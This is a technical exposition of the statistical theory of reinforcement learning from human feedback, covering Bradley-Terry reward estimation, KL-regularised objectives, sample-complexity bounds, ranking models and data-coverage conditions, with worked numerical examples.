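# Theoretical guarantees for RLHF: pessimistic reward learning, KL-regularised bandits and finite-sample bounds

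## RLHF as a statistical problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to build a numerical score for responses, then trains the model to produce responses that score highly. Theorists study what this procedure can guarantee, specifically how many comparisons it takes to make the score accurate enough and whether an accurate score leads to a good model.

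The procedure has two main stages, reward modelling and policy tuning, which follow supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes all three steps. In reward modelling, the developer replaces the output layer of a pretrained language model with a head that produces a single number, and fits the result to the comparisons. In policy tuning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses with a high learned reward, under a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting point. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update. In one record from the survey's running example, an annotator compared two models' answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other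 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for more recent information, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The reward fit uses only that preference, which is one bit of data, and has no measure of how much better the preferred answer was.

### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, a context arrives, the learner chooses an action, and the reward depends only on that context and action. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treat the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, as a contextual bandit problem in which the prompt x is the context and the whole response a is the action. Prompts come from a fixed distribution ρ. A policy π maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses, and the reference policy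 π0 is the model from which tuning starts. The annotators' choices depend on a true reward r⋆(x,a), which nobody observes.

A more detailed model would treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Treating the whole response as a single action is reasonable when annotators judge it as a whole and look only at the current prompt, as Zhu and colleagues assume they do for InstructGPT. It suits long conversations less well, because each answer influences the next question. Their paper also extends its results to sequences of decisions.

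The translation also creates an enormous number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so a guarantee that worsens in proportion to the number of actions is useless. Most of the theory therefore assumes a linear reward, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The bounds then depend on d. To indicate how large d can be, Liu and colleagues list the length of the internal representation in several language models: 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fixing φ is a simplification, because InstructGPT's developers trained the features along with the last layer.

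### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn r⋆ from choices, one needs a rule that connects the two. The Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of preferring a¹ to a² the sigmoid of their reward difference:

P(a¹ ≻ a² | x) = σ(r⋆(x,a¹) − r⋆(x,a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the better response is preferred with probability 73%, and if they differ by 2, with probability 88%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Replacing the sigmoid with the normal distribution function gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which usually produces a very similar fit.

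The substantive assumption of the Bradley-Terry model is what Hamilton and colleagues call the transitivity of odds. If annotators prefer a to b at odds of 3 to 1, and b to c at 2 to 1, then they must prefer a to c at 6 to 1. This is equivalent to assuming that a single number can represent each response's appeal. No Bradley-Terry reward exists for a population in which one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and another prefers c to a.

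Given n comparisons, with a_i^w the preferred and a_i^l the rejected response to prompt x_i, the log-likelihood of a reward function r is

ℓ(r) = Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, a_i^w) − r(x_i, a_i^l)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function that maximizes this sum. For a linear reward, the argument of σ becomes θ·(φ(x_i, a_i^w) − φ(x_i, a_i^l)), and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Suppose there are two responses to one prompt, with an unconstrained reward for each. If annotators chose the first 73 times out of 100, the estimated difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If they chose it all 100 times, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so no finite estimate exists. This is one reason the theorems restrict θ to a ball of known radius.

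Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to r(x,a) leaves the probability of every label unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the difference between the two rewards. No amount of data can therefore distinguish r(x,a) from r(x,a) + c(x). In a linear model, the same cancellation removes any feature that takes equal values on both responses, such as the length of the prompt. Theorists handle this ambiguity by fixing a convention. For instance, Zhu and colleagues require the coordinates of θ to sum to zero.

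Adding c(x) changes the reward of every response to x by the same amount, so it preserves their order and spacing and does not affect the choice between them. But because the data do not determine c(x), rewards cannot be compared across prompts. We cannot tell from the data whether the model serves a medical question better than a request for a poem, or whether even the best available response is acceptable.

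The scale of the reward, by contrast, is recoverable because annotators are inconsistent. If they always chose the response with the higher reward, a difference of 0.01 and a difference of 10 would produce identical labels. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem this causes. One policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected reward but wins only one in ten error-free comparisons.

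### Two objectives and the Gibbs policy

Papers on RLHF disagree about what the tuned policy should maximise. Zhu and colleagues use the expected true reward, E[r⋆(x,a)], with x drawn from ρ and a from π. Its maximiser can be a policy that always gives the highest-reward response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, instead use the regularised value

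J(π) = E[r⋆(x,a)] − β E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))].

Here KL(π‖π0) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over responses a. It is zero when the policies agree and infinite when π can produce a response that π0 cannot. "Reverse KL" refers to the order of the arguments, with the average taken under the new policy π. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly departures from π0 are penalised. Xiong and colleagues write η for β, and Liu and colleagues write τ.

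The regularised value has an explicit maximiser. Fix a prompt and a reward function r, and define

π_r(a|x) = π0(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ_a π0(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = −β Σ_a π(a|x) log( π(a|x) / (π0(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β)) )

= β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and KL(π‖π_r) is non-negative and zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique maximiser. This Gibbs policy reweights each response's probability under the reference model by a factor exponential in its reward. Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift c(x), but this ambiguity does not affect π_r because the shift multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

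Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 0 and 1, and π0 assigns them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At β = 0.5 the unnormalised weights are 0.9 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.74, so the Gibbs policy picks the better response 45% of the time. This share rises to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1 and falls to about 15% at β = 2.

| Policy (β = 0.5) | Expected reward | KL from π0 | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
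| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Always the better response | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

The policy in the last row is perfect under one objective but worse than no tuning under the other, so a theorem about one objective does not automatically apply to the other.

The right objective depends on the purpose of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues present it as a safeguard against policies that drift far from π0 and exploit errors in the learned reward. On that view, policies should still be judged by the true reward alone. Xiong and colleagues argue that the diversity and fidelity of the reference model's output are valuable in themselves, and that maximising reward alone would destroy them. They observe that a policy that maximises a "safety reward" tends to refuse every request. On their view, the penalty is part of the goal. The refusal example depends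 on the choice of r⋆, because a reward that also counted helpfulness would not favour constant refusal.

### Gap, sample complexity and regret

The suboptimality gap of a learned policy is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. The gap depends on which value is used, so the choice must always be stated. For the regularised value, the derivation above shows that the gap equals β E[KL(π‖π⋆)], where π⋆ is the Gibbs policy of the true reward. In the table, the policy that always picks the better response has a regularised gap of about 0.40 and a reward gap of zero.

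Sample complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, taken over the random draw of prompts, responses and labels. Xu and colleagues count comparisons separately from the steps a learner takes in its environment because human judgements usually cost more.

Regret applies when learning and data collection go on together. It is the sum of the gaps of the policies used in rounds 1 to T:

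Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)].

If regret grows no faster than √T, the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√T, so on the order of 1/ε² rounds are enough to bring the average below ε. Minimising regret still calls for different behaviour from minimising sample complexity. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that sample complexity counts every comparison equally, whereas regret depends on which options the learner compares. For example, comparing the best option with itself adds no regret but yields no information.

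Every comparison involves two responses, and papers differ on whether both count towards regret. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, average the shortfalls of the two policies that generated the pair. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) counts only one policy's shortfall, measured in the regularised value. The learner may then use the other policy purely to gather information, however poor its responses. Counting only one policy suits paid annotation better than a live product whose users receive both responses.

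A typical theorem bounds the gap by C√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. To guarantee a gap of at most ε, it is therefore enough to have C²d/ε² comparisons, usually summarised as order d/ε². Halving ε quadruples this number, and doubling d doubles it. The bound holds for every reward function in the assumed class, including the least favourable, so a particular problem may need far fewer comparisons. Showing that no method can use fewer in the worst case requires a separate lower bound.

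A developer cannot use the formula alone to decide how much data to buy. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, on rewards between 0 and 1, d/ε² is 409,600. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA 2 project started from 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs, which would be more than enough if C² were 1 but far too few if C² were 100. Proofs seldom aim for a tight C, and C often includes quantities that can be very large, such as how poorly the data cover the relevant responses. The bound also holds only if its assumptions do, and it does not account for computation. A method can need few comparisons and still require a maximisation that nobody knows how to carry out.

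### The standing assumptions

Five assumptions recur, in addition to the Bradley-Terry model itself.

- Realisability: the true reward lies in the class of functions that the learner fits. In the linear case, some θ reproduces r⋆ exactly from the given features.
- Bounded rewards: r⋆ takes values in a known range, commonly 0 to 1, or the lengths of θ and φ have known limits. Without this, annotators could be almost perfectly consistent, and their labels would then reveal little about the size of a reward difference.
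- Independent labels: given the prompt and the two responses, a label does not depend on earlier labels. The learner may choose the pair in the light of past data, but an annotator who copies a colleague or tires over the day violates the condition.
- An exact fit: the learner finds the true maximum of the likelihood. For a linear reward this is realistic, because the log-likelihood is concave in θ. For a neural network it is an idealisation.
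- An exact policy optimiser: given any reward, the learner obtains the best policy for it. Xiong and colleagues call this a "policy improvement oracle", which returns the Gibbs policy, and they adopt it expressly to set computational difficulties aside. The normaliser Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and PPO only approximates the result.

The bounded-reward condition is mostly a matter of convention, and better algorithms could bring practice closer to the assumed exact fit. Realisability and independent labels are assumptions about people, and more computing power does not make them true.

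### Offline, online and hybrid data

In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed set of comparisons, so its performance depends on whether they cover the responses a good policy would give. In the online setting, the learner chooses which responses to show annotators during training, so it can fill gaps in the data, and regret is a natural measure of its performance. The hybrid setting starts with a fixed set of comparisons and adds to it.

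Xiong and colleagues formalise the hybrid case as T batches of m comparisons. In each batch the learner updates a pair of policies on all the data so far, draws m prompts, samples one response from each policy, and collects the labels. This is closer to practice than the purely offline or purely online setting. They note that Anthropic's early RLHF work collected fresh comparisons roughly weekly, and that the LLaMA 2 team kept its open-source data in the mixture throughout. Updating in batches suits human annotation because retraining a large model after every label is impractical.

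### Origins

The theory began with work on search engines. In 2009 Yue and Joachims, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, proposed learning from pairwise comparisons inferred from users' behaviour. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the case of K fixed options and obtained expected regret of order (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is the margin above one half by which the best option beats the runner-up. Preference-based reinforcement learning extended the approach to comparisons between whole sequences of actions, but the early work offered experiments and few proofs. Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time analysis in 2020, showing that with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and access to a simulator, on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons suffice, up to logarithms and under a transitivity condition.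 In 2021 Pacchiano and colleagues modelled preferences using a linear function of trajectory features passed through a sigmoid, and proved that regret grows as √T up to logarithms, although their bounds still depended on the number of states. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) moved to general function approximation, which can accommodate large state spaces. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues addressed the language-model pipeline directly, analysing the quality of the policy learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and later that year Xiong and colleagues added the KL penalty to the objective.

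## Estimating a linear reward from comparisons

When the reward is linear, fitting a reward model means estimating the d weights in θ. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ from n comparisons. Let z_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ, the data covariance, be the average of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

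‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here θ⋆ is the true weight vector, B is the largest Euclidean norm the learner allows for θ, I is the identity matrix, and C is a universal constant. γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. The result holds for fixed prompts and responses, so the probability 1 − δ is only over the annotators' labels.

### What the norm measures

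The subscript on the norm means ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv). With λ = 0, the squared error is

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σ_i (θ̂·z_i − θ⋆·z_i)²,

which is the average squared error in the estimated reward differences, taken over the pairs that annotators actually compared. Suppose the reward has two features, length and politeness (and set aside the convention that the weights sum to zero). In 990 of 1,000 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of length alone, and in the other 10 by one unit of politeness alone. Σ is then diagonal, with entries 0.99 and 0.01. An error of 0.1 in this norm could be an error of 0.1 in the length weight, but it could equally be an error of 1 in the politeness weight. A small error in this norm therefore need not give a good policy, as the next section explains.

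If no comparison varies a feature, the norm defined by Σ does not measure errors in that feature's weight. Adding λI to Σ makes those errors count a little, but also adds the term λB² to the bound. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. λ can be 0 when Σ is invertible, or when the conventions on θ already exclude every direction in the null space of Σ.

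The simplest case of this kind has one prompt and a separate weight for each response. The comparisons form a graph with a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair. Shifting all the weights by the same amount is always a direction in the null space of Σ, but the sum-to-zero convention rules it out. If the graph is connected, the null space contains no other direction, and λ = 0 is allowed. If the graph has two disconnected pieces, no amount of data within the pieces shows how the responses in one compare with those in the other.

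### Why the bound holds

Let ℓ(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood, which θ̂ minimises. The proof compares the curvature of ℓ with the noise in its gradient at θ⋆.

The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is the average of σ′(θ·z_i) z_i z_iᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. Every slope is at least γ, so ℓ curves by at least γ along the directions that the data cover. Writing Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆, this gives

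ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ⋆) + ∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.

Because θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆). Rearranging and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ ≤ g·‖Δ‖_(Σ+λI),

where g is the size of ∇ℓ(θ⋆) in the norm of (Σ+λI)⁻¹.

The gradient at the true parameter is averaged noise. If y_i is 1 when the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the true probability of that preference, then

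∇ℓ(θ⋆) = −(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) z_i.

The errors y_i − p_i are independent, with mean zero and variance at most 1/4, so they largely cancel. The inverse covariance in the norm puts all d directions on the same scale, so each contributes at most 1/(4n) to the expected value of g², for a total of at most d/(4n). By a concentration inequality, g² is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ.

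Both θ̂ and θ⋆ have length at most B, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2B and λ‖Δ‖² ≤ 4λB². With u = ‖Δ‖_(Σ+λI), the inequalities combine into u² ≤ (2g/γ)u + 4λB², which implies u ≤ 2g/γ + 2B√λ. Substituting the bound on g gives the result.

If the learner's loss slightly exceeds the minimum, the bound still holds with a corresponding extra term. The argument depends more heavily on the labels being independent. If each label appeared ten times among the n comparisons, the noise would cancel only as fast as it does with n/10 independent comparisons. Zhu and colleagues say the rate √(d/n) is optimal, citing a lower bound that Shah and colleagues proved in 2015 for responses with separate weights.

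### The size of γ

The slope of the sigmoid at w is 1/(2 + e^w + e^(−w)). It is 1/4 at w = 0 and falls exponentially as w moves away from zero, so γ is its value at the largest possible reward difference. The number of comparisons needed for a given error is proportional to 1/γ².

| Largest reward difference | Chance that annotators prefer the better response | γ | Factor 1/γ² in n |
|---|---|---|---|
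| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 490 million |

When two responses differ in reward by 10, annotators choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and only those rare choices help distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 12.

The number of comparisons therefore depends heavily on the assumed range of rewards. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, multiplying the 409,600 comparisons by 1/γ² gives about 10.6 million if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 9.3 billion if they can differ by 5. Assuming rewards between 0 and 1 keeps the factor small, but under the Bradley-Terry model it also means that annotators prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time.

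The published lemma understates this factor. If every feature vector has length at most L and θ has length at most B, each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. The lemma defines γ with LB in the exponent, but its proof in the appendix correctly uses 2LB. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also restates the result with a number of comparisons proportional to exp(4LB), which matches 1/γ² for differences of 2LB. For LB = 5, the printed formula gives the second row of the table and the correct one gives the third, which requires about 21,000 times as many comparisons.

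However, 1/γ² is often too pessimistic. Suppose annotators repeatedly compare a single pair whose true reward difference is 5. In large samples, the variance of the estimated difference is about 1/(n·p(1−p)), where p is the chance of preferring the better response. Since p(1−p) is the slope of the sigmoid at 5, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons. The expression 1/(γ²ε²) from the lemma gives 2.3 million. The lemma's figure is larger because the proof combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible label variance, 1/4, even though the labels have almost no noise where the loss is flat.

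### Rankings of several responses

Annotators can also rank K responses to a prompt at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. The annotator picks the best of the K responses, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of those that remain, and so on. With three responses whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has probability

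e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

Maximising the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly gives the full-ranking MLE. According to Zhu and colleagues, InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted those with the Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data, splitting still recovers the true reward, because under the Plackett-Luce model each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent, since an annotator who ranks a above b and b above c has also ranked a above c. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), on learning rewards from the rankings of vision-language models, says that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

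Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for each estimator, where n is now the number of rankings and Σ averages over all the pairs within them. For the split estimator, the bound has the same form as for single comparisons. For the full-ranking MLE, the term (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) is multiplied by K⁴, which is 256 for K = 4 and 6,561 for K = 9, and γ shrinks to the order of exp(−4LB).

This does not mean that splitting is better, because the two estimators are identical at K = 2 and their bounds still differ. The difference must therefore come from the proofs. Zhu and colleagues say that the dependence on K is probably loose, and they treat K as a small constant because people struggle to rank many items. Both proofs in their appendix also contain a faulty step. They bound the squared length of the noise vector by a multiple of d + log(1/δ), but that vector has nK(K−1)/2 entries, so its squared length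 grows with n. Keeping the weighting by the inverse covariance, as in the proof for pairs, repairs the step and yields the stated rates.

Comparing large-sample variances is more informative. The variance of the full-ranking MLE approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, the smallest that well-behaved estimators can attain, so the full-ranking MLE is at least as efficient as the split estimator. The split estimator has a "sandwich" variance H⁻¹E[GGᵀ]H⁻¹, where H is the expected curvature of its loss and G is the gradient contributed by one ranking. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal H and the variance would reduce to H⁻¹.

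The advantage is easy to calculate when all K responses have equal true rewards and separate weights. For any contrast between the responses, one full ranking carries information (K − h)/(K − 1), where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A split ranking carries 3K/(4(K+1)), and one comparison of a randomly chosen pair carries 1/(2(K−1)). Dividing the information from either type of ranking by the information from one random comparison gives the number of independent comparisons that ranking is worth.

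| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Value of the full ranking | Value of the split ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 comparisons | 3.6 comparisons |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 comparisons | 10.8 comparisons |

In this case, splitting each ranking into pairs increases the variance by about 6% at K = 4 and 14% at K = 9. Counting the pairs as independent data is a greater danger, because it treats a ranking of nine items as 36 comparisons, about three times as much evidence as the ranking provides.

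Simulations by Zhu and colleagues agree with this pattern. They drew the features and θ⋆ from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings, and fitted both estimators. Both errors fell as n grew, and the full-ranking MLE had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9 than at K = 4. Since the simulated annotators followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, the test favours the full-ranking MLE, which relies on the whole model. The split estimator requires only the pairwise probabilities to be correct, so it could be the safer choice if people are careless when ranking the middle of long lists.

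### Comparisons of whole trajectories

In a conversation or a task with several steps, annotators may compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of H states and actions. The probability that an annotator prefers one trajectory to another is usually assumed to be the sigmoid of the difference in their total rewards. The proof for single responses also applies here if z_i is the difference between the features summed over each trajectory.

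The range of rewards grows with the number of steps H, because two rewards that can differ by 2LB at each step can differ by 2HLB in total. This gives γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2HLB) + e^(2HLB)). If step rewards can differ by up to 1, ten steps are enough to reach the last row of the earlier table. The published statement of this result omits the term e^(2HLB), which would keep γ above 1/3 for any number of steps. The proof keeps the term, and the guarantee deteriorates exponentially with H unless total rewards are bounded independently of H. The published statement also has d·log(1/δ) where the proof obtains d + log(1/δ).

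Trajectory comparisons also require broader data. Suppose the best policy takes one particular action at each of ten steps, and the data contain that action half the time, independently at each step. Every step is well represented, but only one trajectory in 1,024 contains all ten correct actions. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough in general. With two or more steps, there are problems in which every method leaves a gap that does not shrink with the number of comparisons, even though the true reward is a sum of step rewards. Covering each step separately is the standard condition when the learner observes each step's reward, but comparison labels give information only about total rewards.

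Asking annotators to compare individual actions instead of whole trajectories avoids the long sums of rewards. Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both analyse a version in which the probability of preferring an action depends on the total reward it would lead to if every later action were optimal. The relevant range is then that of the advantage, which is the difference in total reward between an action and the best one, and this can be far smaller than the range over whole trajectories. However, the model assumes that annotators can foresee how well an optimal continuation would go, which is difficult early in a long conversation.

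### General reward classes

The curvature proof depends on the reward being linear in θ. Zhu and colleagues extend it to rewards that are smooth but nonlinear in θ, but the bound then contains a term proportional to the largest second derivative of the reward. That term does not shrink as n grows, so the bound does not approach zero.

Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the size of the class of reward functions. For a finite class of M functions, a guarantee that holds for all of them at once introduces a factor of order log M. For an infinite class, the bracketing number N(ε) replaces M. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other and differing by at most ε in total, that bound the label probabilities for every pair of trajectories. N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets such that the label probabilities of every reward function in the class lie inside at least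 one of them. It is closely related to the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within ε. For preference labels the two are of the same order, because a label has only two values.

The learner fits the MLE and keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a constant times log(N(1/n)/δ) of the maximum. With high probability, this set contains the true reward. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for the learned policy replaces d + log(1/δ) with log(N(1/n)/δ) and keeps the factor 1/γ². For linear rewards, log N(ε) is at most of order d log(BL/ε), so the theorem matches the earlier rate up to logarithms. It can also improve the exponent, since 1/γ² is about exp(2r_max) if all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, which is smaller than exp(4LB).

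This settles the statistical question for any realisable class of moderate size, but not for a large neural network. If the network depends smoothly on its parameters, a crude count makes log N roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With seven billion parameters and a few million comparisons, the bound exceeds any plausible range of rewards.

### Estimating in one pass

Even for a linear reward, the MLE has no closed form, so an optimiser must go through the data repeatedly. Computation grows like n log n for a single fit to n comparisons, and like n² log n if the learner refits after every new label. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLE with an estimator that uses each comparison once and then discards it.

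The method, a form of online mirror descent, stores the current estimate θ_t and a d × d matrix that accumulates the curvature of past losses. When a label arrives, it computes the gradient of that one comparison's loss, multiplies it by the inverse of the matrix, takes a step, and projects the result back into the allowed set. The time per comparison does not grow with the number already processed. The matrix weights each past comparison by the slope of the sigmoid near the estimate at the time, whereas the proof for the MLE used the worst-case slope γ for every comparison.

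That weighting reduces the error bound to order √(d/(γn)), from √(d/n)/γ for the MLE, leaving out logarithms and the regularisation term. The required number of comparisons falls by a factor of 1/γ, or about 150 when rewards differ by up to 5. One factor of 1/γ remains, and the section on exploration covers whether online data collection can remove it. The better upper bound does not show that the MLE itself performs worse. In the example of a single pair with a difference of 5, the number of comparisons the MLE needed also scaled only with 1/γ in large samples.

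Li and colleagues tested the method on a public preference dataset of about 64,000 prompts, using the last-layer features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (d = 4,096). In one experiment, each method could use 6,400 comparisons, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Choice of comparisons | Estimator | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | MLE | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
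| Random | One-pass | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| Most uncertain | MLE | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| Most uncertain | One-pass | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

The one-pass method was clearly faster, by more than a factor of three. The differences in accuracy were about as large as the spread between runs (0.3 to 0.6 points), and the one-pass method was slightly less accurate with random comparisons. In a separate test on 30,000 random comparisons, it was more accurate than the MLE, most noticeably during the first 10,000.

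These experiments provide little evidence about the theorem, because its constants are far too large for data of this size. The theorem's regularisation weight is 84√2·η(dL² + BL³), where η is a step size of about BL + 1.35. With L = B = 1 and d = 4,096, the weight is about 1.1 million. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the curvature in any direction, so after 30,000 comparisons the regularisation would still contribute more than 30 times as much curvature as the data.

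## Data coverage and the failure of the argmax policy

The estimation bound controls the average error over the pairs that annotators compared. A policy may produce quite different responses, and the bound is useful for that policy only if the data cover them. Papers often call coverage "concentrability" and define it in several ways, some much stricter than others.

### Covering one policy or every policy

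For a linear reward, let φ̄_π be the mean feature vector of policy π, the average of φ(x,a) over prompts from ρ and responses from π. The expected reward of π is V(π) = θ⋆·φ̄_π. If Σ is invertible, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error in the estimated value:

|(θ̂ − θ⋆)·φ̄_π| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ × ‖φ̄_π‖_(Σ⁻¹).

The first factor is the estimation error from the previous section. The second is the coverage number of π, which depends on the policy and the choice of pairs but not on the labels. In the earlier example, 990 of 1,000 comparisons varied length and 10 varied politeness. A policy whose mean feature vector is one unit of length has a coverage number of about 1. A policy with one unit of politeness instead has a coverage number of 10. The estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so evaluating the second policy as accurately as the first takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

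Single-policy coverage means that the coverage number of the best policy π⋆ is small. All-policy coverage means that the same bound holds for the coverage number of every policy, including π⋆, so it implies single-policy coverage. The converse does not hold.

To see why the argmax policy π̂ needs the stronger condition, write V̂ for the estimated value and split the gap into three differences:

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

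Single-policy coverage keeps the first difference small, and the middle one is at most zero because π̂ maximises V̂. The last difference is how much V̂ overestimates the value of π̂. Since π̂ picks the responses with the highest estimates, it tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high. These can lie anywhere, including where data are sparse, so single-policy coverage does not limit this difference, but all-policy coverage does. The next section removes it by maximising a lower confidence bound instead of V̂.

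### The reference vector

Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the coverage number defined above can be infinite even when the data settle which response is better. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0,1) or its negative, so Σ has a 1 in the second diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. With λI added to make Σ invertible, the coverage number of the policy that always gives the first response is

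√( 1/λ + 1/(1+λ) ),

which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The culprit is the first feature. Both responses share it, so the data contain no information about its weight, but the weight has no bearing on the choice either.

The remedy is to subtract a fixed reference vector v from every feature vector and measure ‖φ̄_π − v‖ instead. This lowers every policy's value by the same amount, θ⋆·v, so their ranking doesn't change. With v = (1,0), the first response's features become (0,1), and its coverage number is 1/√(1+λ), which is at most 1.

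Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward over a reference distribution of responses, which for a linear reward amounts to setting v to that distribution's mean feature vector. They recommend using the distribution that generated one of the two responses in each compared pair. Subtracting the mean cancels any feature that depends only on the prompt. The coverage number measures how far a policy's mean features differ from the reference distribution's, and it is zero for a policy that matches the reference.

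### Coverage for general reward classes

Without a feature vector, one can compare errors directly. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, do so for data in which annotators rate single responses. Their measure at a prompt x and response a is

D²(x,a) = sup (r(x,a) − r′(x,a))² / E[(r − r′)²],

where the supremum runs over pairs of reward functions in the learner's class and the expectation is over the rated responses. It is the worst ratio of squared error at one response to average squared error on the data. All-policy coverage requires D²(x,a) to stay below a single limit D² at every prompt and response. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define a single-policy version, which averages D²(x,a) over the responses of π⋆.

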